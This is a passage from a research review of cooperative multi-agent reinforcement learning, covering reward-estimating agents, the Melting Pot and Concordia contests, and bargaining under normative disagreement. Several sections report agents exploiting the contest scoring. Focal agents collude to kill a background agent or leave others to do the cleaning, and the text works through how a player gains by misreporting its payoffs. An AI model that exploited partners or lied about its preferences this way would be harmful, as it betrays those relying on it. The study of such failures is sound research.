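own advantage + α × (average estimated advantage of the others).

An estimated advantage is how much better things went for a co-player than the agent's own critic predicted. If an agent strips a patch of apples, its critic's value estimates for the others fall, so training makes that action less likely.

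They tested these methods in Escape Room, Clean Up and Commons Harvest. This version of Escape Room had five agents, and at least three had to pull the lever before the others could leave, so the best possible total was 2 × 10 − 3 = 17. Clean Up had five agents and Commons Harvest seven. The table gives average returns over eight training runs. The prosocial agents with estimates used the modified policy gradient, and the inequity-averse agents with estimates used the modified reward.

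| Agents | Escape Room: total | Clean Up: total | Clean Up: worst-off | Commons Harvest: total | Commons Harvest: worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | −0.3 | 248 | 5.4 | 211 | 27.9 |
| Prosocial, true rewards | 17.0 | 1,530 | 0.0 | 657 | 0.6 |
| Prosocial, estimates | 15.7 | 1,286 | 83.1 | 416 | 8.5 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 17.0 | 964 | 95.9 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Inequity-averse, estimates | 17.0 | 1,353 | 251.5 | 271 | 0.3 |

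In Escape Room and Clean Up, agents that estimated the others' rewards did about as well as agents that saw the true rewards. In Commons Harvest, prosocial agents earned more in total with true rewards, though one of them collected about 560 of the group's 657. The estimates were weakest in this game, where the large fines that agents can impose on each other dominated what the reward model learned.

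Inequity-averse agents did better in Clean Up with estimates of their co-players' rewards than with the true rewards, but only the agents with estimates had a look-ahead, so this comparison doesn't show that estimates are better. The look-ahead added the critic's estimate of what a co-player would earn next. Without it, an agent that has just cleaned the river looks poor even though apples will soon grow for it, so an agent averse to being ahead stops eating. Adding the look-ahead doubled the group's return in Clean Up.

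### Who does the cleaning

The agents that produced the most in Clean Up often divided the work unevenly. Among prosocial agents with true rewards, the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning, while the richest ate a third of the apples and hardly cleaned. With estimated rewards and the modified policy gradient, the two poorest still did 89% of the cleaning but received more apples. Inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards each did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples.

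The estimates alone don't explain this difference. Among prosocial agents that used the same kind of estimates in their reward, one or two did nothing but clean. How agents used information about others therefore mattered as much as whether it was exact.

More accurate information also didn't get the agents to share the work in Escape Room. The same three agents pulled the lever in every episode and lost 1 each time. The researchers then gave inequity-averse agents a running record of everyone's estimated returns, which reduced the reward of any agent that had been ahead. These agents shared the work of pulling the lever, and the worst-off gained 1.27 per episode on average, but the total reward fell from 17 to about 13.

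The loss came from poor coordination, as the agents lacked a way to agree on whose turn it was. Each agent pulled the lever on the first step with about 35% probability, apparently independently of the others, so exactly three did so only 18% of the time. In a related test with prosocial agents, replacing the private records with one shared record of true returns made little difference.

### Limited views and different values

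In the main experiments, every agent could see the whole map. The researchers also tested Clean Up and Commons Harvest with agents that saw only a 15 × 15 window around themselves. Prosocial agents using the modified policy gradient still earned about 1,280 in Clean Up. In Commons Harvest they earned 646, compared with 187 for selfish agents, after longer training than before.

Inequity-averse agents with the look-ahead earned nothing in Clean Up unless they had a memory, and even then they earned only about 400. Their reward estimates were still accurate, with a correlation of at least 0.98 with the true rewards. The look-ahead caused the failure, probably because the critic's estimates were wrong for positions in parts of the map it hadn't learned to value. Removing the look-ahead raised the group's return from 0 to 111, and adding it to agents that saw the true rewards reduced their return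 to zero.

The limited view also makes the method's information requirement harder to meet. An agent that sees the whole map can work out what a co-player sees, but an agent with a small window needs the co-player to share its observations. MADDPG has the same difficulty.

To test agents with different interests, the researchers let two of the five agents in Clean Up value an apple at 2 instead of 1. An agent that values apples at 1 then underestimates what a high-value co-player gains from each apple. Estimates still led to a better result for the worst-off agent:

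| Social preference | Worst-off agent, true rewards | Worst-off agent, estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 1 | 101 |
| Inequity aversion | 117 | 224 |
| Social value orientation | 16 | 121 |

This was a mild test, because all five agents still wanted apples. It also couldn't show whether wrong estimates mislead an agent, because even the agents that saw the true rewards didn't respond to the difference in values. High-value agents ate about as many apples as the others in every group, so they got about twice the return.

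A harder case would be an agent that benefits from clean water but has no use for apples. Its co-players would see it cleaning, judge it to be badly off and leave apples for it. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't handle agents that are rewarded for different events. They suggest that an agent's guesses about others' rewards, which it bases on its own, could be corrected with evidence from the others' choices.

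### What each method needs

Methods that don't use the other agents' rewards usually make another assumption instead. The table lists what each method uses in training or play, beyond the agent's own observations and return.

| Method | Others' rewards | Others' policies or parameters | Others' actions or observations | Main further assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learners | No | No | No | Payoffs and starting points that favour cooperation |
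| Marden and colleagues' rule | No | No | No | Every agent follows the rule |
| VDN and QMIX | One team reward | Yes | Yes | One designer trains the whole team |
| MADDPG | No | Yes, or a learned model | Yes | Agents share data in training |
| Prosociality, social value orientation and inequity aversion | Yes | No | No | Rewards are in comparable units |
| *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* | No | No | Yes | The same events reward every agent |
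| LOLA | Yes | Yes, or an estimate | Only to estimate parameters | The co-player is a naive learner |
| Advantage Alignment | Yes | No | Yes | The co-player maximises its own return |
| M-FOS and COALA-PG | No | Optional for M-FOS | Yes | Co-players restart their learning many times |
| RUSP | Yes, in training | No | Yes | A designer can mix the agents' rewards |
| Training against random fixed strategies | No | No | Yes | The pool covers the relevant behaviour |
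| HBA and HOP | No | No | Yes | A designer can list possible types or goals |
| amTFT | Yes, in training | No | Yes | A designer can simulate the game beforehand |
| S++ | Yes | No | Yes | The payoffs are known before play |
| LIO | Yes | Yes, or a learned model | Yes | Incentive payments arrive |
| Contracts | Only to choose suitable terms | No | Yes | Somebody enforces payment |
| Mediators | Only the mediator | No | Only the mediator | Agents can't take back their moves |
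| DRIVE | Yes, as reported by neighbours | No | No | Reports are honest and in the same units |

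## Does learned cooperation survive a change of partners?

Most of the cooperative agents described so far played with partners they had trained with. When paired with a stranger, an agent may fail to cooperate even though the stranger is willing, as the self-play Hanabi agents did when they misread each other's hints. It may also keep cooperating with a stranger who exploits it, as prosocial agents do in the prisoner's dilemma. A useful test therefore needs both willing and exploitative strangers.

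### The Melting Pot protocol

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, introduced a set of tests for this purpose. Each test combines a substrate, which is the game itself with its map and rules, and a background population, which is a group of agents that the researchers prepared in advance. Together they form a scenario. A test works like this:

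1. Researchers train a group of agents in the substrate by any method and for as long as they like. They may even let the agents see each other's rewards.
2. The tester draws some agents from this group, called focal agents, and puts them in the substrate with background agents they have never met.
3. Everyone plays without updating their networks, so a focal agent can adapt only by remembering what has happened in the episode.
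4. The score is the average return of the focal agents. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), which expanded the suite to over 50 substrates and 250 scenarios, explains that the total return of all the players would not work everywhere, because in zero-sum games it is always zero.

Leibo and colleagues compare the problem to that of a carmaker that doesn't know whether its self-driving cars will be a small minority or a majority on the road. In resident mode, the focal agents being tested outnumber the background agents, which shows whether they keep cooperating when a few newcomers join. In visitor mode, the focal agents are the minority and may have to adapt to how the others behave. A third mode fills every place with copies of one focal agent, to see what would happen if everyone behaved as it does.

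The tester draws each focal agent independently, so a group can't rely on a fixed division of labour. Suppose seven agents trained together in Clean Up, and two learned to clean while five learned to pick apples. Four independent draws from these seven include no cleaner about 26% of the time. In the third mode, the group always lacks either cleaners or apple pickers.

### Visiting a population that retaliates

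In one of the substrates, Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix, eight agents walk around a map and collect two kinds of resource, one for cooperation and one for defection. When one agent hits another with a beam, the two play a round of the prisoner's dilemma, and each mixes the two moves in proportion to the resources it carries. With the payoffs used earlier, an agent carrying three cooperation resources and one defection resource gets 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 5 = 3.5 from a partner who fully cooperates, and the partner gets 2.25. Agents can't see what others are carrying, but they can watch what others pick up.

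In one test scenario from *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024), the focal agents visit a population that plays grim trigger. A visitor that defects fully gains 2 in its first encounter with such a partner and loses 2 in each later one, so it breaks even over two encounters and loses overall if there are more.

A harder version mixes partners that retaliate after one, two or three defections. If the three types are equally common, a visitor that defects once gains 2 immediately but loses an average of 2/3 in each later encounter with the same partner, so defecting is worthwhile only if fewer than three such encounters remain. The visitor has to work this out from the few encounters in an episode, and it can't find out how tolerant a partner is without risking retaliation.

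Researchers train these background agents by reinforcement learning too, but with extra help from a designer, who decides how an agent should behave, rewards a network for the corresponding events in the game, and can link several learned behaviours with a short program. In Clean Up, for example, Leibo and colleagues made a background agent that cleans only if others are cleaning. They then watched each candidate background agent play 10 to 30 episodes and rejected any that didn't behave as intended.

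### What the scores mean

Returns differ greatly between games, so Leibo and colleagues put them on a common scale:

score = (return − worst return) / (best return − worst return),

where the worst and best returns are those of the worst and best agents tried in the scenario. If these are 10 and 60, an agent that earns 35 scores 0.5. The worst agent is often one that moves at random, and the best is often an "exploiter", which trains directly on the test scenario for up to a billion steps.

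A score of 1 therefore doesn't mean that an agent did as well as possible. In Clean Up and the open version of Commons Harvest, the exploiters did poorly because they were selfish learners in games that require cooperation. In some competitive games, they failed because the background agents were too strong to learn against from scratch.

### Selfish and prosocial training

Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three algorithms (A3C, V-MPO and OPRE) in all 21 original substrates. They also trained a prosocial version of each algorithm, which maximised the group's average return, in every substrate that was not zero-sum.

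Overall, the prosocial agents scored lower with strangers than the selfish ones did. In Stag Hunt, two of the prosocial algorithms did about as well in training as their selfish counterparts but scored closer to random play in the test scenarios. All their training partners cooperated, so they never learned how to respond to one who didn't.

Clean Up gave the opposite result. Only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random. Selfish training produces hardly any cleaning, so selfish agents have little cooperation to carry over to new partners. Leibo and colleagues conclude that doing well across the suite will require agents that can be selfish or prosocial depending on the situation.

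The ranking also depends on whose returns count. On average, background agents earned more with prosocial agents than with selfish ones. In Chicken they earned much more, though the gains were spread slightly less equally among them, probably because not all of them found a prosocial agent to exploit. A carmaker might prefer the selfish agents, while other road users would prefer the prosocial ones.

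### The 2023 contest

The Melting Pot contest invited outside teams to do better. More than 600 people in over 100 teams took part, and entrants had to supply agents for four games:

| Game | Players | Source of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix | 8 | Each agent gains by defecting against the partner it meets |
| Clean Up | 7 | Each would rather pick apples than clean |
| Allelopathic Harvest | 16 | Berries ripen faster if most are the same colour, but agents prefer different colours and would rather eat than plant |
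| Territory: Rooms | 9 | Each has a room of its own but can break into others' rooms and seize their walls |

Teams first tested their agents on 22 public scenarios. For the next ten days, they could submit agents for testing on a sample of 12 hidden scenarios and revise them based on the scores. For the final ranking, Trivedi and colleagues ran up to three entries from each of 23 teams on all 51 hidden scenarios, usually for 80 episodes each. They scaled the scores so that 0 matched the worst result of earlier baselines and 1 matched the best. Eight of the 23 teams scored above 1.

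Learned agents did not beat the best hand-written ones. The winning team, Marlshmallows, used no learning at all and wrote a separate program for each game:

- **Clean Up:** the agents walk to the west wall and stand side by side. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners and the others in the line pick apples. A cleaner leaves the river if it has seen no waste for 20 steps or if enough others are in the water.
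- **Territory: Rooms:** each agent starts with a fixed sequence of turns and shots from the beam that claims walls. It treats neighbours that don't do the same as outsiders, and later attacks outsiders and takes their walls.
- **Allelopathic Harvest:** the agents eat ripe berries, replant others in red, and shoot any green player that comes within range. A second version prefers green berries.
- **Prisoner's Dilemma:** the agents collect red resources, which represent defection, whenever they can see any.

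Another leading team, monkey_king, also wrote its rules by hand and had its agents line up by the river in Clean Up until step 30. Lining up divides the work well because the roles depend on where the agents stand, so any four of them can split the job, whichever ones the tester picks. But an agent can also use such signals to recognize the players on its own side. In the prisoner's dilemma, monkey_king's agents tried to cooperate and switched to defecting after others had defected against them five times.

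Trivedi and colleagues credit the winner's success partly to its simple rules, which let the team watch its agents, find mistakes and fix them one by one. They suggest that trained agents might do better in games that are harder to understand.

Learned agents were also among the eight that beat the baselines, but they too relied on a lot of human judgement. Tess-v1 trained its agents with rewards it had written for each game, including a reward of 30 for meeting another player while carrying cooperation resources and, in Territory: Rooms, a reward of 1 for killing another agent. Another team, rookie, combined VDN, the value-decomposition method described earlier, with its own rules. In Allelopathic Harvest, it tried to mark its agents by turning them blue, an unpopular colour, but it did badly because it had confused red with blue in its display.

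The teams' experience gives mixed support for training with varied partners. Rookie added selfish players to its training in Clean Up and saw its agents improve. MeltingTeam added background agents from the public scenarios and found that they made little difference and slowed training. When it switched scenarios between episodes, training became unstable because reward sizes differed so much, and the team ran out of time to fix this. Neither team ran a careful comparison.

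### High scores at the strangers' expense

Only focal agents counted towards the score, so a team could gain by having its agents cooperate with each other and exploit everyone else. In one public scenario, a single unconditional cooperator joins a focal group in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose seven focal agents and this visitor meet each other equally often. If everyone cooperates, each gets 3 per encounter. If the focal agents defect only against the visitor, their average rises to (6 × 3 + 5)/7 ≈ 3.29, while the visitor's falls to 0.

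Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high focal returns often left the background agents with low returns, particularly if the teams had written their agents' rules by hand. In one episode of Territory: Rooms, two focal agents worked together to kill the only background agent and then shared its territory. In Clean Up, some focal agents lined up to recognise each other, started cleaning so that background agents would join in, and then went to eat apples while the background agents cleaned.

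The top two teams also did very badly in some games and made up for it in others. A statistical analysis of eight entries rated the winner's ability in the prisoner's dilemma as the lowest of all. The organisers concluded that they should have ranked teams separately on each game, used more than one measure of group welfare, and made the hidden scenarios more different from the public ones. They had expected learned agents not to exploit the difference between focal and background players, and had not allowed for hand-written agents.

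*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the best entries were actually good at cooperating. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the social demands it makes, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues kept seven of these demands and estimated each entry's ability to meet each demand, along with a base rate for scenarios without that demand. In their model, an entry's expected score in a scenario is the product of seven numbers, one for each demand. Each number is the entry's ability if the scenario makes that demand and the base rate if it doesn't.

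For example, take two entries and a scenario that demands only reciprocity:

| | Base rate | Ability in reciprocity | Expected score, no demands | Expected score, reciprocity needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Entry A** | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| **Entry B** | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Entry A wins both times, although entry B is better at reciprocity. The contest results looked similar. High-scoring entries had higher base rates, while some low-scoring entries were better at reciprocity, following conventions and dealing with newcomers. Several learned entries also had high base rates, so the pattern was not limited to hand-written rules.

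These estimates are rough. Some demands appeared in only a few scenarios, Tešić and colleagues kept only the demands that were associated with lower scores, and the labels predicted performance poorly for several entries. A high base rate may just mean that an agent is good at moving around and collecting things. This is not a flaw, but a high base rate does make a high place in the contest weak evidence of skill at cooperating with strangers.

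### Learning about strangers from recordings

Melting Pot lets agents train in the substrate without limit. But a company whose agent will deal with customers or competitors may have only records of past dealings to train it on. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from such records and can't try an action to see how others respond.

*Molten Pot* tests this with about a terabyte of recorded play from five Melting Pot substrates and 47 scenarios. It has three settings, each more demanding than the last:

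1. The agent learns from recordings of one scenario and faces the same background population in the test.
2. It learns from recordings of all the scenarios in a substrate, and nobody tells it which kind of partner it is facing.
3. It learns from some scenarios and faces others, which differ from them in a chosen respect.

Four standard offline algorithms showed clear limitations in learning social strategies that work across these settings. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* (2026), a notice for a seminar on the benchmark by Claude Formanek, calls this problem a "social robustness gap". Existing algorithms may achieve high returns but often fail when the social situation changes, such as when agents switch roles or partners retaliate sooner.

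A change in partners' tolerance can greatly reduce an agent's earnings. Suppose all the partners in the recordings retaliate only after a third defection. Over ten encounters, an agent does well by defecting twice and then cooperating, which earns 2 × 5 + 8 × 3 = 34, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout. If it plays the same way against partners that retaliate after the first defection, it earns 5, then 1, then nothing in the remaining eight encounters, a total of 6. An agent that noticed the retaliation and kept defecting would earn 14.

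Some failures in the third setting may be unavoidable. If the recordings contain only tolerant partners, no algorithm can learn from them how strict ones behave. An algorithm could still learn to be cautious, or to change its behaviour when a partner does something unexpected. The second setting is a fairer test of whether an algorithm can tell partners apart, because its recordings cover every kind of partner the agent will meet.

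### Language models among strangers

Language-model agents start with a good deal of information about cooperation, and they can talk to a stranger before deciding whether to trust it. The successor to the Melting Pot contest tested how much this helps, and *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Concordia is a text-based simulator in which a game master describes the situation, decides what happens when agents attempt an action, and keeps score.

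All the agents ran on the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Entrants wrote only the code around it, which could store memories, do calculations and decide what to ask the model. This prevented richer teams from winning by paying for a better model. The contest used five kinds of situation, which the organisers labelled in advance with the abilities they expected each to require:

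| Environment | Situation | Expected abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then play a prisoner's dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt | Persuasion, following conventions, discouraging antisocial behaviour, calculation |
| Pub Coordination | Friends with different favourites choose a pub, and some pubs close unexpectedly | Coordination, persuasion, handling hidden information, using social networks |
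| Haggling | Merchants bargain over prices | Negotiation, calculation |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers choose each day between striking for higher pay and earning a wage | Persuasion, discouraging antisocial behaviour, calculation |
| State Formation | Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and must also satisfy their own people | Negotiation, persuasion |

As in Melting Pot, agents were sometimes in the majority and sometimes visitors. The background players included naive altruists, stubborn characters and conditional cooperators. Cooperating was beneficial in most scenarios, but the organisers added some with uncooperative partners to test whether agents could protect themselves.

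Twenty-five teams submitted agents. Their average score on 14 hidden scenarios was 0.43, where 0 is the lowest score theoretically possible and 1 the highest. Results varied widely, and the average in one scenario was close to 0.9. Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' baseline, the rational agent. Common failures included losing track of the goal, getting distracted and making selfish choices, although Smith and colleagues relied on a language model to identify many of these from the records.

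Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Smith and colleagues also found that skill at persuasion most distinguished the best agents from the baseline.

With only five environments, however, it is hard to separate the effect of an ability from the effect of the environment that calls for it. Four of the five have the persuasion label, so the apparent effect of persuasion is largely a comparison between haggling and the other four. Only the pub game has the coordination label and only the reality show has the label for following conventions, and those games may be difficult for other reasons.

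The scores are also weak evidence of what current models can do, because Gemma 2 is a small model from 2024 and at times failed to produce a relevant answer. But greater ability doesn't guarantee cooperation or protect a model from exploitation, as the experiments with *OpenSocialJax* and GPT-OSS-120B showed.

Every agent in the Concordia contest used the same model, so the contest could not show what happens in groups that mix different models. Two copies of one model may reach an agreement easily because they interpret a situation in the same way. Agents from different companies would often lack this advantage, much as separately trained Hanabi agents did.

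### Partners that researchers designed

The background agents in Melting Pot behave in ways their designers thought of, such as free-riding, taking turns or retaliating after two defections. An agent that copes with all of them may still fail with a stranger who does something the designers didn't imagine. Hiding the scenarios from entrants only partly addresses this. Trivedi and colleagues suspected that their hidden scenarios were too similar to the public ones, in which case the scores overstate how well agents would do with new partners. Several Concordia entrants, however, reported much lower scores on the hidden scenarios than on the public ones, even though both sets varied the same five situations.

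The tests also vary partners' behavior more than their rewards. In Clean Up, for example, an apple gives every player the same reward. Allelopathic Harvest is an exception, because its players prefer different berries. Neither contest tested agents in a game whose rewards they had to infer from scratch.

Background agents don't keep learning, and they have no owner who wants them to win. A real competitor could study an agent and train against it. Marlshmallows, for example, used an opening sequence in Territory: Rooms to identify friends. An outsider that fired its beam in the same pattern could pass as a friend and attack later.

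One way to find such weaknesses is to search for a partner that exposes them. Lauffer and colleagues did this in Overcooked and found a partner with whom a self-play agent failed almost completely. An average over a fixed set of scenarios could easily miss a partner like that. But a search doesn't show how likely an agent is to meet the partner it finds.

Another option is to let entrants face each other. In the final round of the Concordia contest, the leading agents played together, so they met strangers that the organisers had not designed. If the hand-written agents from the Melting Pot contest had played each other in Territory: Rooms, each team's agents might have taken the others for outsiders and attacked them. But the Concordia finalists still had more in common than most strangers do, because they all ran on the same language model and their designers all knew that the organisers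 would judge the agents on cooperation.

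## Can agents cooperate when they disagree about what is fair?

Two agents can both be willing to cooperate and still fail, because each has a different outcome in mind. Suppose they can reach either of two agreements:

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Sum | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreement A** | 10 | 4 | 14 | 4 |
| **Agreement B** | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| **No agreement** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

An agent that maximises the sum of the payoffs insists on A, and one that protects the worst-off insists on B. If each treats the other's choice as defection and punishes it, both get 1, which is less than either would get if they agreed on A or on B.

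*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "normative disagreement" for cases where developers have separately trained their agents on inconsistent welfare functions. This could easily happen, because research on altruistic agents usually maximises the sum of returns, as *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* notes, while fair-objective methods favour more equal outcomes.

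The disagreement arises in mixed-motive coordination problems, which Stastny and colleagues also call bargaining problems. These games have several Pareto-optimal equilibria, and the players all want to reach one but prefer different ones. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no player can do better without another doing worse.

Some of these problems have an obvious solution. In Bach or Stravinsky, two friends want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. If each gets 3 at the preferred concert and 2 at the other, they can toss a coin and expect 2.5 each. But suppose the payoffs are (4, 1) at one concert and (2, 2) at the other. The first concert gives the higher total, and the second is better for the worse-off friend. Tossing a coin gives the highest Nash welfare, which is the product of their expected payoffs (3 × 1.5 = 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert).

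Some demands can't be justified by any principle of fairness. If the possible payoffs were (15, 10) and (1, 11), the second player would prefer (1, 11), but that outcome has a lower total, more inequality and a lower payoff for the worse-off player. Stastny and colleagues argue that no impartial welfare function, meaning one that ignores which player is which, would favour it.

### Cooperators from separate training runs

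Stastny and colleagues tested LOLA, which has no explicit welfare function, and a version of amTFT, which extends tit-for-tat to Markov games. Their version of amTFT accepts any welfare function, not just the sum of returns. They used it with the sum and with the sum minus a penalty for inequality.

The agents played four games. Two of them, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the usual coin game, each have one obvious cooperative outcome. The other two were a repeated concert game with payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2), and a new coin game in which two coins appear at a time. Both players must step on one coin together to collect it, and one player benefits more. Only the player of the matching colour can collect the other coin. The players' total payoff is highest if they always take the shared coin, but a rule that penalises inequality lets the disadvantaged player sometimes take a coin alone.

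A pair of agents could get the top score by maximizing either welfare function, so the score didn't favour one idea of fairness. In the prisoner's dilemma and the usual coin game, agents from separate training runs typically cooperated. In the two bargaining games, separately trained agents with the same welfare function did slightly worse than agents trained together, and those with different welfare functions did much worse.

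Agents can also end up with conflicting norms by accident. In the repeated concert game, separate runs of LOLA settled on different concerts, so agents from different runs often failed to meet. In the new coin game, amTFT agents sometimes punished their partners for trying to follow another welfare function, which they mistook for defection.

The researchers discarded some runs before making these comparisons, including those in which amTFT agents trained on the sum of rewards but learned the more equal outcome. Nearly all LOLA agents in the new coin game favoured equal outcomes, so sorting them by welfare function made little difference.

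### Agents that accept more than one norm

Stastny and colleagues then gave amTFT a list of acceptable welfare functions instead of just one. The new agent works like this:

1. It starts by following one welfare function from its list.
2. If its partner seems to be following a different welfare function, it picks again from its list.
3. If its partner is defecting, it punishes, as the original amTFT does.

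In the new coin game, an agent that accepted only the sum scored 0.82 with a separately trained partner that did the same, and 0.12 with one that accepted only the inequality-averse function. With a partner that accepted either, it scored 0.69. In the repeated concert game, the two agents failed to coordinate only when they accepted no function in common.

But a partner can exploit this flexibility. If player 1 in the opening example accepts either agreement and player 2 accepts only B, they will settle on B. Suppose that two flexible agents are equally likely to settle on A or B. Their owners then face this choice:

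| | Player 2 is flexible | Player 2 insists on B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 is flexible** | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |
| **Player 1 insists on A** | 10, 4 | 1, 1 |

This is a game of Chicken, in which insisting is like refusing to swerve.

An agent could also accept both agreements but choose its favourite more often. Suppose both agents choose again after every mismatch. If each chooses A and B equally often, they need two attempts on average to match. If each chooses its favourite 90% of the time, they match with probability 0.18 and need between five and six attempts on average.

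### Conventions among agents with different tastes

Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, studied whether agents with conflicting preferences can settle on a convention by learning together. They used Allelopathic Harvest, a berry-planting game later used in the Melting Pot contest, with 24 independent learners and 685 berry plants in five colours. All the agents benefit if one colour takes over, but they disagree about which, because each gets a reward of 2 for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other.

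The researchers varied the agents' tastes and the colours at the start of each episode:

| Berries at the start | All agents have the same favourite | Four equal groups with different favourites |
|---|---|---|
| **One colour** | Highest rewards | Highest rewards, but unequal |
| **Five colours in equal numbers** | Lower rewards | Lowest rewards |

When the field started with berries of five colours, even agents that preferred the same colour had a free-rider problem. They stopped planting once about 58% of the berries were one colour. More planting would have helped everyone, but each agent earned more by eating while others planted.

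Groups with different favourites also struggled to get started, because planting a colour that few others support may be a waste of time. Agents in four equal groups removed each other from the game more often and earned less than agents who all had the same favourite. Köster and colleagues also varied the size of the largest group, and found that returns were high only when most agents shared a favourite, and not always then.

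In a longer run, the groups had 11, 5, 4 and 4 members. Each group first planted its own favourite colour, but members of the blue group and later the yellow group switched to planting red, the largest group's favourite. They earned less from each red berry than from a berry of their favourite colour, but a more uniform field produces more berries. The agents reached this convention without a fairness rule and without being told what the others preferred.

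The winning colour can have nothing to do with fairness. When the four groups were equal, making one colour brighter was enough to decide the outcome. In another test, a group of 8 shifted the field towards its favourite colour against a group of 16 if its members valued that colour intensely enough. Agents also coordinated better when they couldn't remove each other from the game.

These conventions took a long time to learn. In one experiment, the researchers drew the 24 players in each episode from a pool of 12 networks, so the most popular colour varied. The agents didn't learn to change their convention to suit each group. Learning a convention together is therefore little help to agents that have not met before.

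### Bargaining over unknown payoffs

Strangers could instead follow a rule for dividing the gains. If the players in the opening example can choose between A and B by lottery, two well-known rules lead to compromises. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the players' gains compared with no agreement. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of its largest possible gain (9 for player 1 and 5 for player 2).

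| Rule | Chance of A | Average payoffs | Does it need comparable units? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | 100% | 10, 4 | Yes |
| Best for the worst-off | 0% | 6, 6 | Yes |
| Nash | 62.5% | 8.5, 4.75 | No |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 53% | 8.11, 4.95 | No |

The sum and the worst-off rule make sense only if utilities are comparable, meaning that one unit is worth the same to both players. Multiplying player 2's payoffs by ten would reverse the choice under both rules, but it would not change the lotteries under the two bargaining solutions.

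Agents could still disagree about which bargaining solution to use. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) presents the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions as sharing four axioms and differing in a fifth. The Nash solution's fifth axiom is that an extra option nobody chooses shouldn't affect the outcome, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution's is roughly that better opportunities for one player shouldn't leave that player worse off. If an agreement worth (2, 7) became available, the Nash solution would stay the same, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would move to (7.43, 5.29), because player 2's best possible payoff would now be 7. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* describes choosing between the two as a choice of axiom rather than of optimiser, so better training can't settle it.

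All four rules need both players' payoffs, and the bargaining solutions also need to know what each player gets without an agreement. A player can gain by lying about this. If player 2 claims it would get 3 without an agreement when it would really get 1, the Nash solution reduces the chance of A to 12.5%. Player 2 then gets 5.75 on average instead of 4.75. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, the same lie raises its payoff from 4.95 to 5.2. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem shows that better rules can't always remove such problems without some other loss.

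Unknown payoffs also make it harder to recognise a principled disagreement. A partner that insists on B may want to protect the worst-off, or it may prefer a payoff of 6 to one of 4. The flexible version of amTFT has to tell principled disagreement from defection, but Stastny and colleagues assume that each agent knows the other's rewards, which they acknowledge may be unrealistic.

*Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) studies a mediator that asks each agent only which way it would like to move the current proposal. Adding up these directions can lead to unfair results. If one agent wants a number as close to 0 as possible and the other wants it as close to 1 as possible, their equal and opposite directions cancel out, so the proposal could stay at 0.1 as easily as at 0.5, depending on where it started. Agents could also lie about their preferred direction.

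### Agreeing on norms in advance

Developers could choose a common rule before their agents meet. Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that even very capable agents might not be able to choose one themselves. Any method of choosing a rule favours one side, so the agents would first have to bargain over the method, and then over how to choose the method.

Torges thinks developers may find it easier to agree because they know less about who will benefit. Suppose two companies each expect their agent to be player 1 half the time. Each expects an average of 7 from A and 6 from B, so both can accept A. But if one company expects to be player 2 80% of the time, it expects only 5.2 from A and prefers B. The other company expects 8.8 from A.

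Agents that are developed separately are more likely to have incompatible norms, and Torges points to similar differences between human cultures. In the ultimatum game, one player offers a second player a share of some money, and both get nothing if the second player refuses. Average offers usually ranged from 42% to 48% among Western university students, but from 25% to 57% across 15 small-scale societies.

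Torges accepts that developers may also fail to agree. If one company commits to a rule first, the others do best to follow it, but in a close race each may commit before seeing what the others have chosen. Developers also can't write a bargaining rule directly into a neural network, so they would have to agree on rewards or training environments.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict between AI systems, suggests that agents could at least agree on an explicit model of the game, including what each should initially believe about the other's private information. This could prevent disputes over whether a threat is credible, though agents with the same model might still insist on different agreements.

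Agents can also limit the damage from disagreement. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) considers players that act through programs whose behaviour can depend on each other's code. The programs can include a routine for renegotiating if their demands clash. In the opening example, player 1 gets at least 6 and player 2 at least 4 from any lottery between A and B. They could therefore commit to replacing (1, 1) with (6, 4) or better, so that neither does worse than if they had given in completely. They don't have to agree on whether A or B is fair, but they must be able to verify each other's commitments. A milder penalty for failing to agree might also make both players more stubborn.

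### Letting agents settle it

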